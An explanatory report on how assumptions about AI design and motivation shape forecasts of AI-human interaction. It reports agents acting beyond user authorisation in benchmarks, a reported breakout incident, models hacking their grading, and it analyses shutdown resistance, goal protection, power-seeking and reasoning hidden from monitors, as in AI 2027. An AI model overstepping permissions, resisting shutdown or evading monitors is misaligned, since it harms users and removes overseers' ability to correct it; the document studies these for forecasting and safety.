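# How assumptions about AI systems shape scenarios and forecasts of AI-human interaction

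## What scenarios and forecasts assume about AI systems

Scenarios and forecasts of AI-human interaction describe what people may use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for, how much they may delegate to them, whether the systems will stay within the limits people set, and how all this may affect work, institutions and safety. Governments, research institutes and independent forecasters publish them, some as stories and some as dates and probabilities. Many of the systems in question do not exist yet, so the people who write about them cannot rely on observation alone. They have to make assumptions about how a system is built, what it pursues, what it can do and how people respond to it. People who make different assumptions can arrive at different futures from the same evidence.

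### An assistant and a contract

Suppose a firm gives an AI assistant access to its accounts and mailbox and asks it to cut software spending. The assistant finds a subscription that nobody has used for four months and that renews on Friday. Will it cancel the subscription without asking?

The question cannot be answered as it stands. If the assistant can only read the accounts and draft text, it cannot cancel anything. If it can log in to the supplier's site but has learned in training to stop before irreversible steps, it will probably write to a manager. If its training rewarded savings and the manager is on holiday, it may well go ahead. And if the firm's finance software holds every cancellation until somebody signs it off, the contract stays in place whatever the assistant does. "Without asking" is also ambiguous, because an assistant can ask for information or for permission. *DelegationBench*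 (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, separates four decisions: act, ask for authorisation, request missing information, and refuse. An assistant that does not know which of two subscriptions the manager meant lacks information, while one that knows which but has not been told whether it may cancel lacks permission, even if it has the password. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) applies this distinction between access and permission to shopping. Its annotators judged whether an agent should not buy, confirm first or buy automatically, while its technical access stayed the same.

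Researchers have begun to measure how often AI agents (systems that act through tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a payment account) overstep their users' authorisation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of overstepping. They ran each task with four models in three harnesses, where a harness is the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. The agents did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, the harness and how much reasoning the model did. It was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing the task and 21.6% when it did not, although the consulting may not have caused the difference.

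None of these figures is the probability that the firm's assistant cancels the contract. Applying the 19.2% to that assistant requires assuming that it resembles those four models, runs in a similar framework, and meets situations like the tasks, which were all based on real cases of an agent overstepping. Knowing which model the assistant uses would not be enough, because the same model can overstep at very different rates in different frameworks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one framework and 27.7% in another. The low rates came from OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask whether it should continue.

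### Scenario, forecast, premise

In this report, a *premise*, or assumption, is a statement that a scenario or forecast takes as given. The same statement can be a premise in one work and a conclusion in another. For example, a study of adoption could conclude that half of all firms will let assistants cancel contracts unattended, and a forecast about lost contracts could use that statement as its starting point.

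A *scenario* is a described course of events that follows from a set of premises, with or without a probability. *Glossary S* from the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, has a similar definition. It describes a scenario as a plausible account that rests on "a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions", but adds that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows that restriction. It sets out five futures for policymakers to test their plans against and does not assess how likely each one is. Other writers on AI present a scenario as their best guess of what will happen.

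A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability. A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated premise is true. An example, with an invented figure, is "if the firm lets the assistant cancel contracts unattended, there is a 10% chance that it will lose a contract it needed within a year." If the firm never allows this, the forecast is untested rather than wrong. IPCC (2018) similarly distinguishes climate projections from predictions, because projections depend on social and technological developments that may never happen. Conditional forecasts also have a practical advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction and review, points out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening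 learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. The report recommends asking how the forecast changes under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices.

Premises can be explicit or tacit. If a premise is explicit, a reader can reject it and see which conclusions depend on it. Each scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has a section listing its assumptions. The Government Office for Science states that its five futures leave out any intervention by the UK government, which is a large assumption for a document about Britain in 2030, but a reasonable one if the purpose is to try out interventions. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and improvement in AI, at whatever rate.

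A tacit premise is one that an argument needs but does not state. The argument "The assistant will not cancel, because the firm's instructions forbid it" needs the further premises that the assistant follows instructions, that this instruction is still in the text the model is working from when it reaches the cancellation page, and that the firm wrote such an instruction in the first place. Qu and colleagues encountered the last of these premises while building their test. The agent Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out which actions the user consented to, but in 17.1% of runs on the same scenarios when they deleted only that passage. Anyone who forecasts from the 0.0% figure has assumed, probably without noticing, that users list what is off-limits, which Qu and colleagues note users rarely do.

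Scenario authors also make assumptions when they choose what to vary. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of the field, quotes Selin as saying that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their makers aim to be neutral. A set of scenarios that varies only how fast AI improves holds all the author's other assumptions fixed.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative scenario that comes up repeatedly below. In it, a fictional American company automates AI research and, during 2027, builds systems that surpass humans at every task. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy but called the story one of many possible futures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.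 They published their premises in supplements, including one on timelines, one on takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) and one on the goals AI systems might have.

### From the system to the outcome

The premises that matter for AI-human interaction fall under four heads.

*Architecture* is how a system is built and run. It covers the components, memory, training method and number of copies, and whether the system acts as one agent or as many separate services. The architecture of the firm's assistant includes the harness and any built-in stop before a payment.

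*Motivation* here means what a system's behaviour tends to bring about across situations, whether or not the system has feelings or consciousness. An assistant that reliably lowers spending by whatever route is open has a different motivation from one that carries out the literal request and stops. Some scenarios depend heavily on an assumption about motivation. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* quotes the UK office's fifth scenario, "Take-Off", in which the systems "have concealed goals to resist control and gain influence" that they picked up inadvertently in training. Without that assumption, the arms race and hasty adoption in the scenario could still happen, but the danger would have to come from something else, such as people misusing the systems.

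*Capability* is what a system can do if directed or inclined to, how reliably, and at what cost. A *response premise* is an assumption about what people, firms and governments do once the system exists.

Architecture, motivation and capability together determine what an AI system does, and the response to it determines the outcome. Two futures from the UK office show how much the response matters. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" assume the same technological trajectory, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear. In the second, firms push people out of most tasks, and widespread job loss follows. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* separates capability from response more strictly. Its three projections for the next 36 months differ only in the speed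 of capability progress, and each then considers regulation and adoption.

Forecasts that seem to conflict are sometimes about different stages of AI progress. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, because software spreads far faster than factory wiring.

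The chain is a simplification in at least two respects. First, people's responses also affect architecture, because people decide how a system may run. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they strongly tended to ask the user to make frequent decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let participants set rules in advance for things the assistant might do unasked, such as permanently deleting an old record. The options were "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never". For a forecaster, an assistant set to "never" is almost a different system from the same assistant set to "do it automatically". Second, a forecaster who relies on the confirmation prompt is also assuming something about people's responses, namely that those who see the prompt read it.

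Capability and motivation are also hard to tell apart from outside, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about the motivation of a strong one. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 models on tasks that each offered a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9%, but it completed just 27% of the tasks, so it may often have lacked the ability to overstep. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate of everyday rates. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping. The two results may be compatible, because three of Zhang's four models completed about 95% of their tasks, which leaves too little variation in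 competence to reveal a correlation.

"AI-human interaction" takes several forms, and the importance of each assumption about AI systems varies among them. When a system is used as a tool, a person directs each step. In delegation, a person sets a task and leaves the steps to the system. In companionship, a person returns to a system for company or comfort. In competition for work, a firm buys a system's output instead of a person's, and the two may never interact. Forecasts of this competition depend heavily on assumptions about cost, reliability and employers' behaviour, and much less on assumptions about the system's motivation. Conflict arises when a system's behaviour and people's aims are incompatible and each side obstructs the other. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system, and disputes about it are usually over assumptions about the system's motivation.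 The Government Office for Science lists systems operating outside human control, and human dependence on AI, among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

### Adding up the combinations

A forecaster who is unsure of the premises can still give one number. The rule is the law of total probability:

P(outcome) = Σ P(combination) × P(outcome | combination)

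The sum runs over all combinations of premises, and the vertical bar means "given". The combinations must not overlap, and together they must cover every case.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an assistant oversteps if it cancels a contract without authority. The assistant has a 0.5 probability of being capable, meaning it can complete a cancellation unaided. A capable assistant has a 0.4 probability of being outcome-seeking, meaning it tends to reduce spending even where its instructions don't address spending. An assistant with both properties oversteps with probability 0.3. Any other assistant oversteps with probability 0.02, through a misunderstanding or slip.

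| Combination | Probability | Chance of overstepping | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and outcome-seeking | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| Any other system | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.076 |

The forecast is 7.6%. A second forecaster might agree with every entry except the 0.4, which she puts at 0.1 because she thinks training seldom produces outcome-seeking systems. The first product then falls to 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, the second rises to 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, and the total is 3.4%. If each forecaster had published only the final percentage, they could argue about the gap for a long time without finding its source.

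The change also makes ordinary slips, rather than outcome-seeking systems, the source of most of the risk. A forecaster who doubts the motivation premise therefore has more reason to check the 0.02 than the 0.3.

A vivid scenario usually corresponds to a single row of the table. The story in which a capable, savings-minded assistant cancels the contract on Friday has a probability of 6%, but a reader absorbed in it may remember the conditional forecast of 30% instead. The 0.4 is also easy to misread. It is the share of *capable* systems that are outcome-seeking, and an estimate based on today's weaker systems would be too low if the training that makes a system capable also makes it outcome-seeking.

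A response premise affects the forecast in the same way. Suppose an approval rule stops nine in ten unauthorised cancellations, whatever kind of system attempts them. If the firm has the rule, its chance of losing a contract this way drops from 7.6% to 0.76%. If there is only an even chance that the firm has the rule, its chance of losing a contract is about 4.2%. In that case, finding out which firms have the rule would improve the forecast more than a better estimate of slips would.

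The formula's inputs have to come from elsewhere, and some authors decline to estimate them. The Government Office for Science argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities will not resolve deep uncertainty, where even the range of possibilities is unknown. It assigns no probabilities to its five futures, so readers can use them to ask how a policy would fare in each one, but not to tell which one to expect.

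## Assumptions about architecture

An AI system's design determines some basic facts about how people can deal with it, such as whether there is one system or thousands of copies, and whether anyone can see how it reached a decision. Forecasters have assumed very different designs, and many of their predictions about people follow from those assumptions. A reader who doubts the assumed design therefore has reason to doubt those predictions, even if the forecaster derived them carefully.

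### Copies of human minds

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that the first truly smart machines will be brain emulations, or "ems", made by scanning a human brain and running a model with the same connections on a fast computer. An em would have the mental habits of the person scanned. Hanson, an economist, then applies standard economics and other sciences to a world in which ems are cheap, markets are competitive and regulation is light.

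Most of Hanson's predictions come from two properties of the design. A firm can copy a trained em exactly, and it can run the copy faster by renting more hardware, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. As long as wages exceed the cost of running an em, someone can profit by making another copy, so wages fall towards that cost. Hanson expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of it once ems from 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. Biological humans in this world can no longer earn wages, so they live on what they own. Their share of all wealth shrinks, but their total wealth grows fast. Hanson suggests that they might be like today's retirees, whom other people rarely kill or rob.

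The difference in speed then keeps ems and humans apart. A typical working em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so a ten-minute conversation with a human would take about a week of the em's own time. An em would have to slow down to deal with humans, and most ems would have little reason to.

Hanson expects short-lived copies called "spurs" to do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of that day. He thinks ems would see this as losing a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, doubts that ems would see it this way, because each spur would be a fully aware emulation with its own identity. The review adds that a spur with only enough energy and computing time for its task would have little chance to work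 out how to resist. A forecast that spurs will end peacefully must therefore assume something about how ems feel or who controls their hardware, as well as that ems can be copied.

Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are as human as anyone alive today. It argues that if Hanson were agnostic about this, about half of the book would cover biological humans, but the actual share is closer to 2%. Hanson concedes that humans' prospects are harder to predict because humans are marginal to the em world. His forecast covers how ems treat each other in much more detail than how they treat humans.

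### One agent with one objective

An older picture has a single machine that improves itself. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, start from an argument that the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Once machines are smart enough to make themselves smarter, they will spot still more improvements and quickly leave human intelligence behind. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this kind of machine familiar to a wider public. The usual model of it is an agent that picks whichever action *a* gives the highest value of

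Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

where *s* runs over possible future states of the world and U(s) measures how well each state meets the agent's objective.

Because U scores states of the world, everything the agent can affect counts toward the score, including what its operators believe and whether they can reach the power switch. The agent evaluates a conversation with a person as it would any other action, and prefers an honest answer to a misleading one only if the honest answer leads to a higher-scoring state. People could expect it to cooperate only as long as cooperation serves its objective. They could also expect it to resist being switched off, since staying in operation helps with almost any objective and is therefore an instrumental goal.

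Drexler (2019), a critic of this architecture, gives the fullest description of it in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He notes that the "classic" model puts all the machinery for developing new abilities inside one opaque agent that modifies itself. He also reports an argument that several such agents would be no safer than one. If they shared their knowledge, objectives and ways of making decisions, they would in effect act as a single agent, and using one to watch another would gain little.

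Hanson thinks that AI software, when it reaches human level in the em era, is quite unlikely to "explode in one small place" and take over the world. He and Yudkowsky argued about this at book length, and the speed of takeoff was one of their main points of disagreement.

### Many services and no central agent

The single-agent picture makes one assumption about architecture (a single integrated system that does its own development) and another about motivation (an objective that covers the whole world). Drexler argues that neither is necessary, even for superintelligence. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can gradually automate AI research. Tools across a whole industry can help develop better tools without any one system rewriting itself. He calls the result *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems with bounded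 tasks, including the development of new services.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is to turn one text into another. Developers score it on the quality and cost of the translation, not on the state of the world. He adds that stronger optimisation narrows such a system further, because any computation it uses for other purposes counts against it, leaving optimised components no spare time to think about world domination.

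In this scenario, people use AI systems as products. Developers decide what information each service receives and how much it retains, and they can restore a saved earlier state. They can also use one service to look for faults in the proposals of another that was built independently. The dangers come mainly from what people do with the services. Drexler lists malicious users, disruption of jobs and privacy, and seductive applications that please the people they harm. The last is a forecast about entertainment and companionship, and it could come true even if no system had aims of its own.

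Drexler's argument is weakest on demand. He argues that self-directed general agents offer no compelling value because services can supply whatever people want done. But someone who only wants money may well prefer an agent that will earn it by any route without supervision. Drexler himself describes such money-maximisers as a particularly difficult problem. He also warns that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he thinks people will probably build agents of the classic kind unless somebody actively prevents it. His forecast is therefore largely that powerful services will arrive before dangerous agents, and that people can use the services to manage the agents.

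### Language-model agents that stop thinking in words

*AI 2027* begins with the language models of 2025. Its fictional company trains a network to predict text and then to follow instructions. It then applies reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success on coding, research and other tasks. By March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed. The human engineers stay on, mostly to manage teams of copies.

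In the same month the company changes how the model reasons, which matters more for its dealings with people than the number of copies does. A language model writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Within the model, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and the only thing that can travel back to the start is the token it has just written. Any chain of reasoning with more steps than the model has layers must therefore pass through written text, where people can read it. This is also a severe bottleneck. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most

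log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits

while the vectors inside the model contain thousands of numbers. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each would hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although the model might not use all of that capacity. Agent-3 feeds its vectors straight back to its early layers. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "neuralese", because people cannot read it. The company's researchers have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts, so they depend on the honesty of the system they are trying to check.

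In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had used neuralese in its frontier models. They guessed that the gain did not yet justify the slower training. A model training on ordinary text can process a whole sentence in parallel because every token is already known, but with neuralese, each step needs the vector from the previous one, so the steps have to run in sequence. They expected the gain to outweigh this slowdown by April 2027, as techniques improved and more of the training took place after the initial text-prediction stage.

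*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post, adds two reasons why the shift to neuralese might not happen. Reasoning in natural language may be a strong local optimum that a model could leave only with a lot of training effort, and being able to read a model's reasoning has business value. The second reason makes neuralese partly a response premise, since a company could have the technique and choose not to use it.

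Much of the scenario depends on this premise. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misaligned behaviour will be much easier to notice and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". They also describe two other ways a model's reasoning could become hard to read. Models might learn an artificial language that people struggle to interpret, or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, so that models get good at passing messages that seem harmless to a monitor.

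| | Brain emulations | Single agent | AI services | Language-model agents in the 2027 story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom or what a person deals with | A copy of a particular human mind | A strategist with its own objective | Separate products with bounded tasks | One of many copies of the same model |
| Number of copies | Very many, most of them short-lived | One, or several that act as one | Many different systems | 200,000 of one model |
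| Memory | The original's memories up to the moment of copying | Held inside the agent | Whatever developers let each service retain | Removable; some of it shared across a company or job type |
| Legibility of reasoning | About as legible as a person's | Opaque | Components may be opaque, but people can inspect what passes between them | English at first, then vectors |
| What "switching it off" means | Ending one copy while others carry on | Stopping the whole system, against its resistance | Withdrawing a product or restoring an earlier version | Ending a copy changes little; stopping the collective is the hard part |

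The last cell reflects what Kokotajlo and colleagues call speculation about Agent-4, the successor to Agent-3. Individual copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, because that happens constantly in ordinary research work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, much as a human organisation does. Testing one copy at a time for resistance to shutdown would miss the collective's efforts to preserve itself.

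Whether AI systems are copies of the same model also affects how well they can check each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses one flaw in ten. Two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will both miss only one in a hundred, but two copies that overlook the same flaws will still miss one in ten. Drexler's adversarial checks require mistakes to be nearly independent, which is why he wants diverse systems. In *AI 2027*, the supervisors wipe a copy's memory and reframe the same problem to see whether its answer changes. This can expose an inconsistent answer, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

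### Whether scaling is enough

A forecaster who starts from language models also has to assume how capable AI can become with their current architecture. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which drew on more than 50 experts in 2023, recorded two broad views on how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), with some experts in between. Some thought the existing architecture would produce the necessary breakthroughs given more computing power, data and money. Others thought that scaling must run into limits and that progress would need significant advances in architecture and algorithms. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is the best-known critic of scaling. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

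The case for scaling is that models have improved faster than would be expected if their design were close to its limits. In 2023 the UK government described agents that frequently got stuck in loops and models that failed at very simple mathematics problems, but those descriptions are now out of date. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, though METR later lowered recent values by up to 20% in a correction.

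Advocates of a new paradigm point to limitations that a bigger model of the same kind would still have. The model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from a mistake unless somebody retrains it or software saves a note. It also has a fixed number of layers, so to track a changing situation it must repeatedly write the situation down, which uses computation and memory. LeCun has long argued for systems that learn to predict the physical world instead of text. These advocates see longer written reasoning and external memory as workarounds, and think better scores show only how much workarounds can achieve.

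METR's figures count against an early stall, but they do not settle the dispute, because they record whether a model finished a task, not which change in its design or training enabled it to. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms, including new paradigms, and half to more computing power. If that is roughly right, scaling has never been tested on its own. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

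If scaling is enough, the systems of the early 2030s will resemble today's. A few companies that can afford the computing power will build them, and people will deal with many copies of a few models that learned from human writing. Evidence about how current agents behave, such as how often they overstep their instructions, would then be a reasonable starting point for forecasts. When these systems arrive depends on continued investment, and so partly on customer demand. The UK government lists slow adoption among the things that could make scaling falter, along with shortages of computing power or data and a plateau in the returns to scale.

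If advanced AI requires a new paradigm, its arrival date is usually later and always less certain, and evidence from today's systems is a weaker guide. If a system learned continuously from its own experience, each person's assistant would become different. Testing one copy for safety would then reveal less about the others, and switching off an assistant could erase something no other copy had learned. A system that learned mainly from video or physical interaction might have no reasoning that people could read. If the new method needed much less computing power, many more people could build such systems, and rules aimed at a few large companies would not cover them.

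Advanced AI could still arrive early even if it requires a new paradigm. In *AI 2027*, scaled-up language models automate much of AI research and help discover neuralese. The scenario combines the early date of the scaling view with the unfamiliar systems of the new-paradigm view. Someone who agrees with LeCun about language models can still expect that sequence, unless they also think language models will contribute little to developing the systems that replace them.

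### What present systems bear out

Hanson's premise about copying has held up better than his premise about brains. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrived, which now looks unlikely. But companies train a model once and run many copies of it, often for a single task, which is close to how he expected firms to use spurs. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to METR's investigation. That supports the assumption in *AI 2027* that forecasters should consider what copies do as a group as well as individually.

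Drexler's premises have a mixed record. One general model now does work that he expected developers to divide among specialised components, but the structure around the model matters as much as he supposed. Qu and colleagues found that the same Claude model overstepped far more often in one framework than in another, which is hard to explain if behaviour depends only on what is inside the model. No system in use today matches the classic self-modifying agent, but this is weak evidence against the single-agent picture, because that picture describes a later and much more capable system.

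A model's written reasoning is partly informative. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's researchers caught models cheating on their grading during training, in part because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), who explain that such text is readable because developers train language models to predict human writing, so the words should mean roughly what they mean to people. This explanation also suggests that legibility could fade without neuralese if reinforcement learning, which rewards results, came to dominate training, since the model would then be under less pressure to use words in their ordinary sense.

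The undated forum explainer *What is neuralese?* states that no publicly available model is known to use neuralese and that nobody has really demonstrated its theoretical benefits. An unreleased model could still use it, and a company would probably try the technique internally first.

Even when a model reasons in plain English, much of its computation happens inside the layers before each token appears and is never written down. A plan with many steps will probably have to appear in the text, but a quick decision to take a shortcut may not. Finding "let's hack" in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of cheating, but its absence is much weaker evidence of honesty. A forecast that relies on people catching misbehaviour by reading the reasoning is more reliable for elaborate schemes than for a small unauthorised step such as cancelling a contract.

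## Assumptions about motivation

Reading a model's reasoning can show what it is doing in a case someone has already run, but forecasters also have to predict behaviour in new cases, often for systems much more capable than today's. Some writers do this by asking what almost any goal would require of a capable agent. Others look at how developers train a system and ask what tendencies that training is likely to produce. The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same system, for instance on whether it will stop when told to.

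Both groups use words such as "goal" and "fear". Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, lets readers take these words as metaphors, because his argument requires only that a capable agent acts as if they applied to it. The arguments below also require only this.

### From a chess goal to self-defence

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He called these tendencies "drives". His standard example is a robot that has no goal except to play chess well. In outline, the argument that Omohundro (2009) gave in *AGI-08 Talk* runs as follows:

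1. The system has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including changes to its own software and hardware.
3. A change that makes it learn or plan better will help with everything it does afterwards, so it has a strong reason to improve itself.
4. Its later versions will modify themselves too. To keep them working towards the present goal, it states that goal explicitly as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it removes inconsistencies from its choices.
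5. A different utility function would redirect all its later behaviour, so it protects the one it has.
6. If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it tries to stay on.
7. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it acquires more of them, with no built-in concern for whoever loses them.

Step 6 applies to almost any agent that plans ahead and has a goal it has not yet achieved. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) derives it from only the goal of playing chess and the fact that a robot can't play while it is off. Step 7 applies almost as widely, but it also requires a goal that more resources would help the agent achieve.

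Steps 3 to 5 require an agent that can change itself. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use cannot improve itself in this sense, although one that does AI research for its developer might influence its successor. Omohundro notes that a modification that subtly altered the system's goals would be a disaster by its present standards, and he concludes that the system will modify itself carefully. An agent that could not check whether an improved version would keep its goals might instead decide not to modify itself. Salib, as his title indicates, rejects the self-improvement drive.

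A robot's behavior also depends on how its goal is written. If the goal is to raise the number in its internal win counter rather than to win games, the robot can edit the counter instead of playing.

Step 4 is the least secure. Omohundro bases it on the expected utility theorem from economics, which shows that an agent can be exploited if its choices do not maximise expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, spending money on each trip. The theorem shows that such an agent can lose money, but not that it will rebuild itself to avoid the loss. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, assumes rational systems that maximise expected utility, so a reader who doubts step 4 can reject that assumption.

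*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined Omohundro's paper and four other well-known predictions. It divided Omohundro's thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very probably would. They found strong support for the weak claim, because each step makes the system better at its original goal.

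Some humans seem to be counterexamples to the strong claim. Plenty of people turn down powerful careers, and few work hard at becoming more rational. The strong claim therefore has to assume either that AI systems will differ from these people or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. It also has to assume that the benefits of becoming a utility maximiser outweigh the drawbacks. An agent might lose values that it failed to write into its utility function. It might also gain little, since humans are inconsistent and still don't fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. Competition makes the second assumption more plausible, because rivals are likely to exploit any weakness they find.

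Finally, the drives have to be strong enough for the agent to sacrifice everything else to them. Armstrong and colleagues think this is plausible for an agent with a simple utility function, but unproven. They conclude that Omohundro's argument is much better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They also suggest reading it as a model of a simplified agent, like supply and demand curves in economics, which a designer can use by explaining where and why a particular system would depart from it.

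### Any goal, similar means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) builds a more general argument from two theses. One of them, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A very intelligent agent could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

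This claim is about which agents are possible, and it has a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal. It rules out predicting that systems will be kind just because they are clever. It does not establish which goals developers will produce, so a prediction that a system will have bad goals needs a further premise about how the system acquires them.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some means are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and agents can pursue such means without one, as most people do when they file tax returns, whatever their other goals.

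Bostrom's caveats make a large difference to forecasts. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy, as long as some copy keeps working towards the goal. The collective of Agent-4 copies in *AI 2027* behaves this way. An agent with access to good advice may not need more intelligence of its own, and resources are worth acquiring only if the agent can get and use them easily enough. But even an agent with a modest goal may keep using resources. If it has to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could go on checking that it really has made 32, as long as nothing else it could do has higher expected utility.

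Convergence is one of three grounds Bostrom gives for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour. If the designers are competent, a forecaster can predict that the agent will pursue the goal they gave it. If the agent began as a copy of a human mind, it may inherit that person's motives, as Hanson assumes in most of his forecasts about ems. Convergence matters most when a forecaster doesn't know what the designers achieved or where the agent's goals came from.

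### What the theorem about power proves

For years the case for instrumental convergence rested on examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of it. The paper uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function R gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

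They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting point, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state with no exit then has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can either stay put or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

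The main result depends on symmetry. Suppose that action *a* leads to a set of possible futures F(a), that action *b* leads to F(b), and that swapping some state labels turns F(b) into a subset of F(a) (φ·F(b) ⊆ F(a), where φ is the swap). If a reward function makes *b* the better choice, rearranging its rewards with φ gives a reward function that makes *a* better. So, ignoring ties, *a* is optimal for at least half of the reward functions produced by shuffling any given function's rewards among the states.

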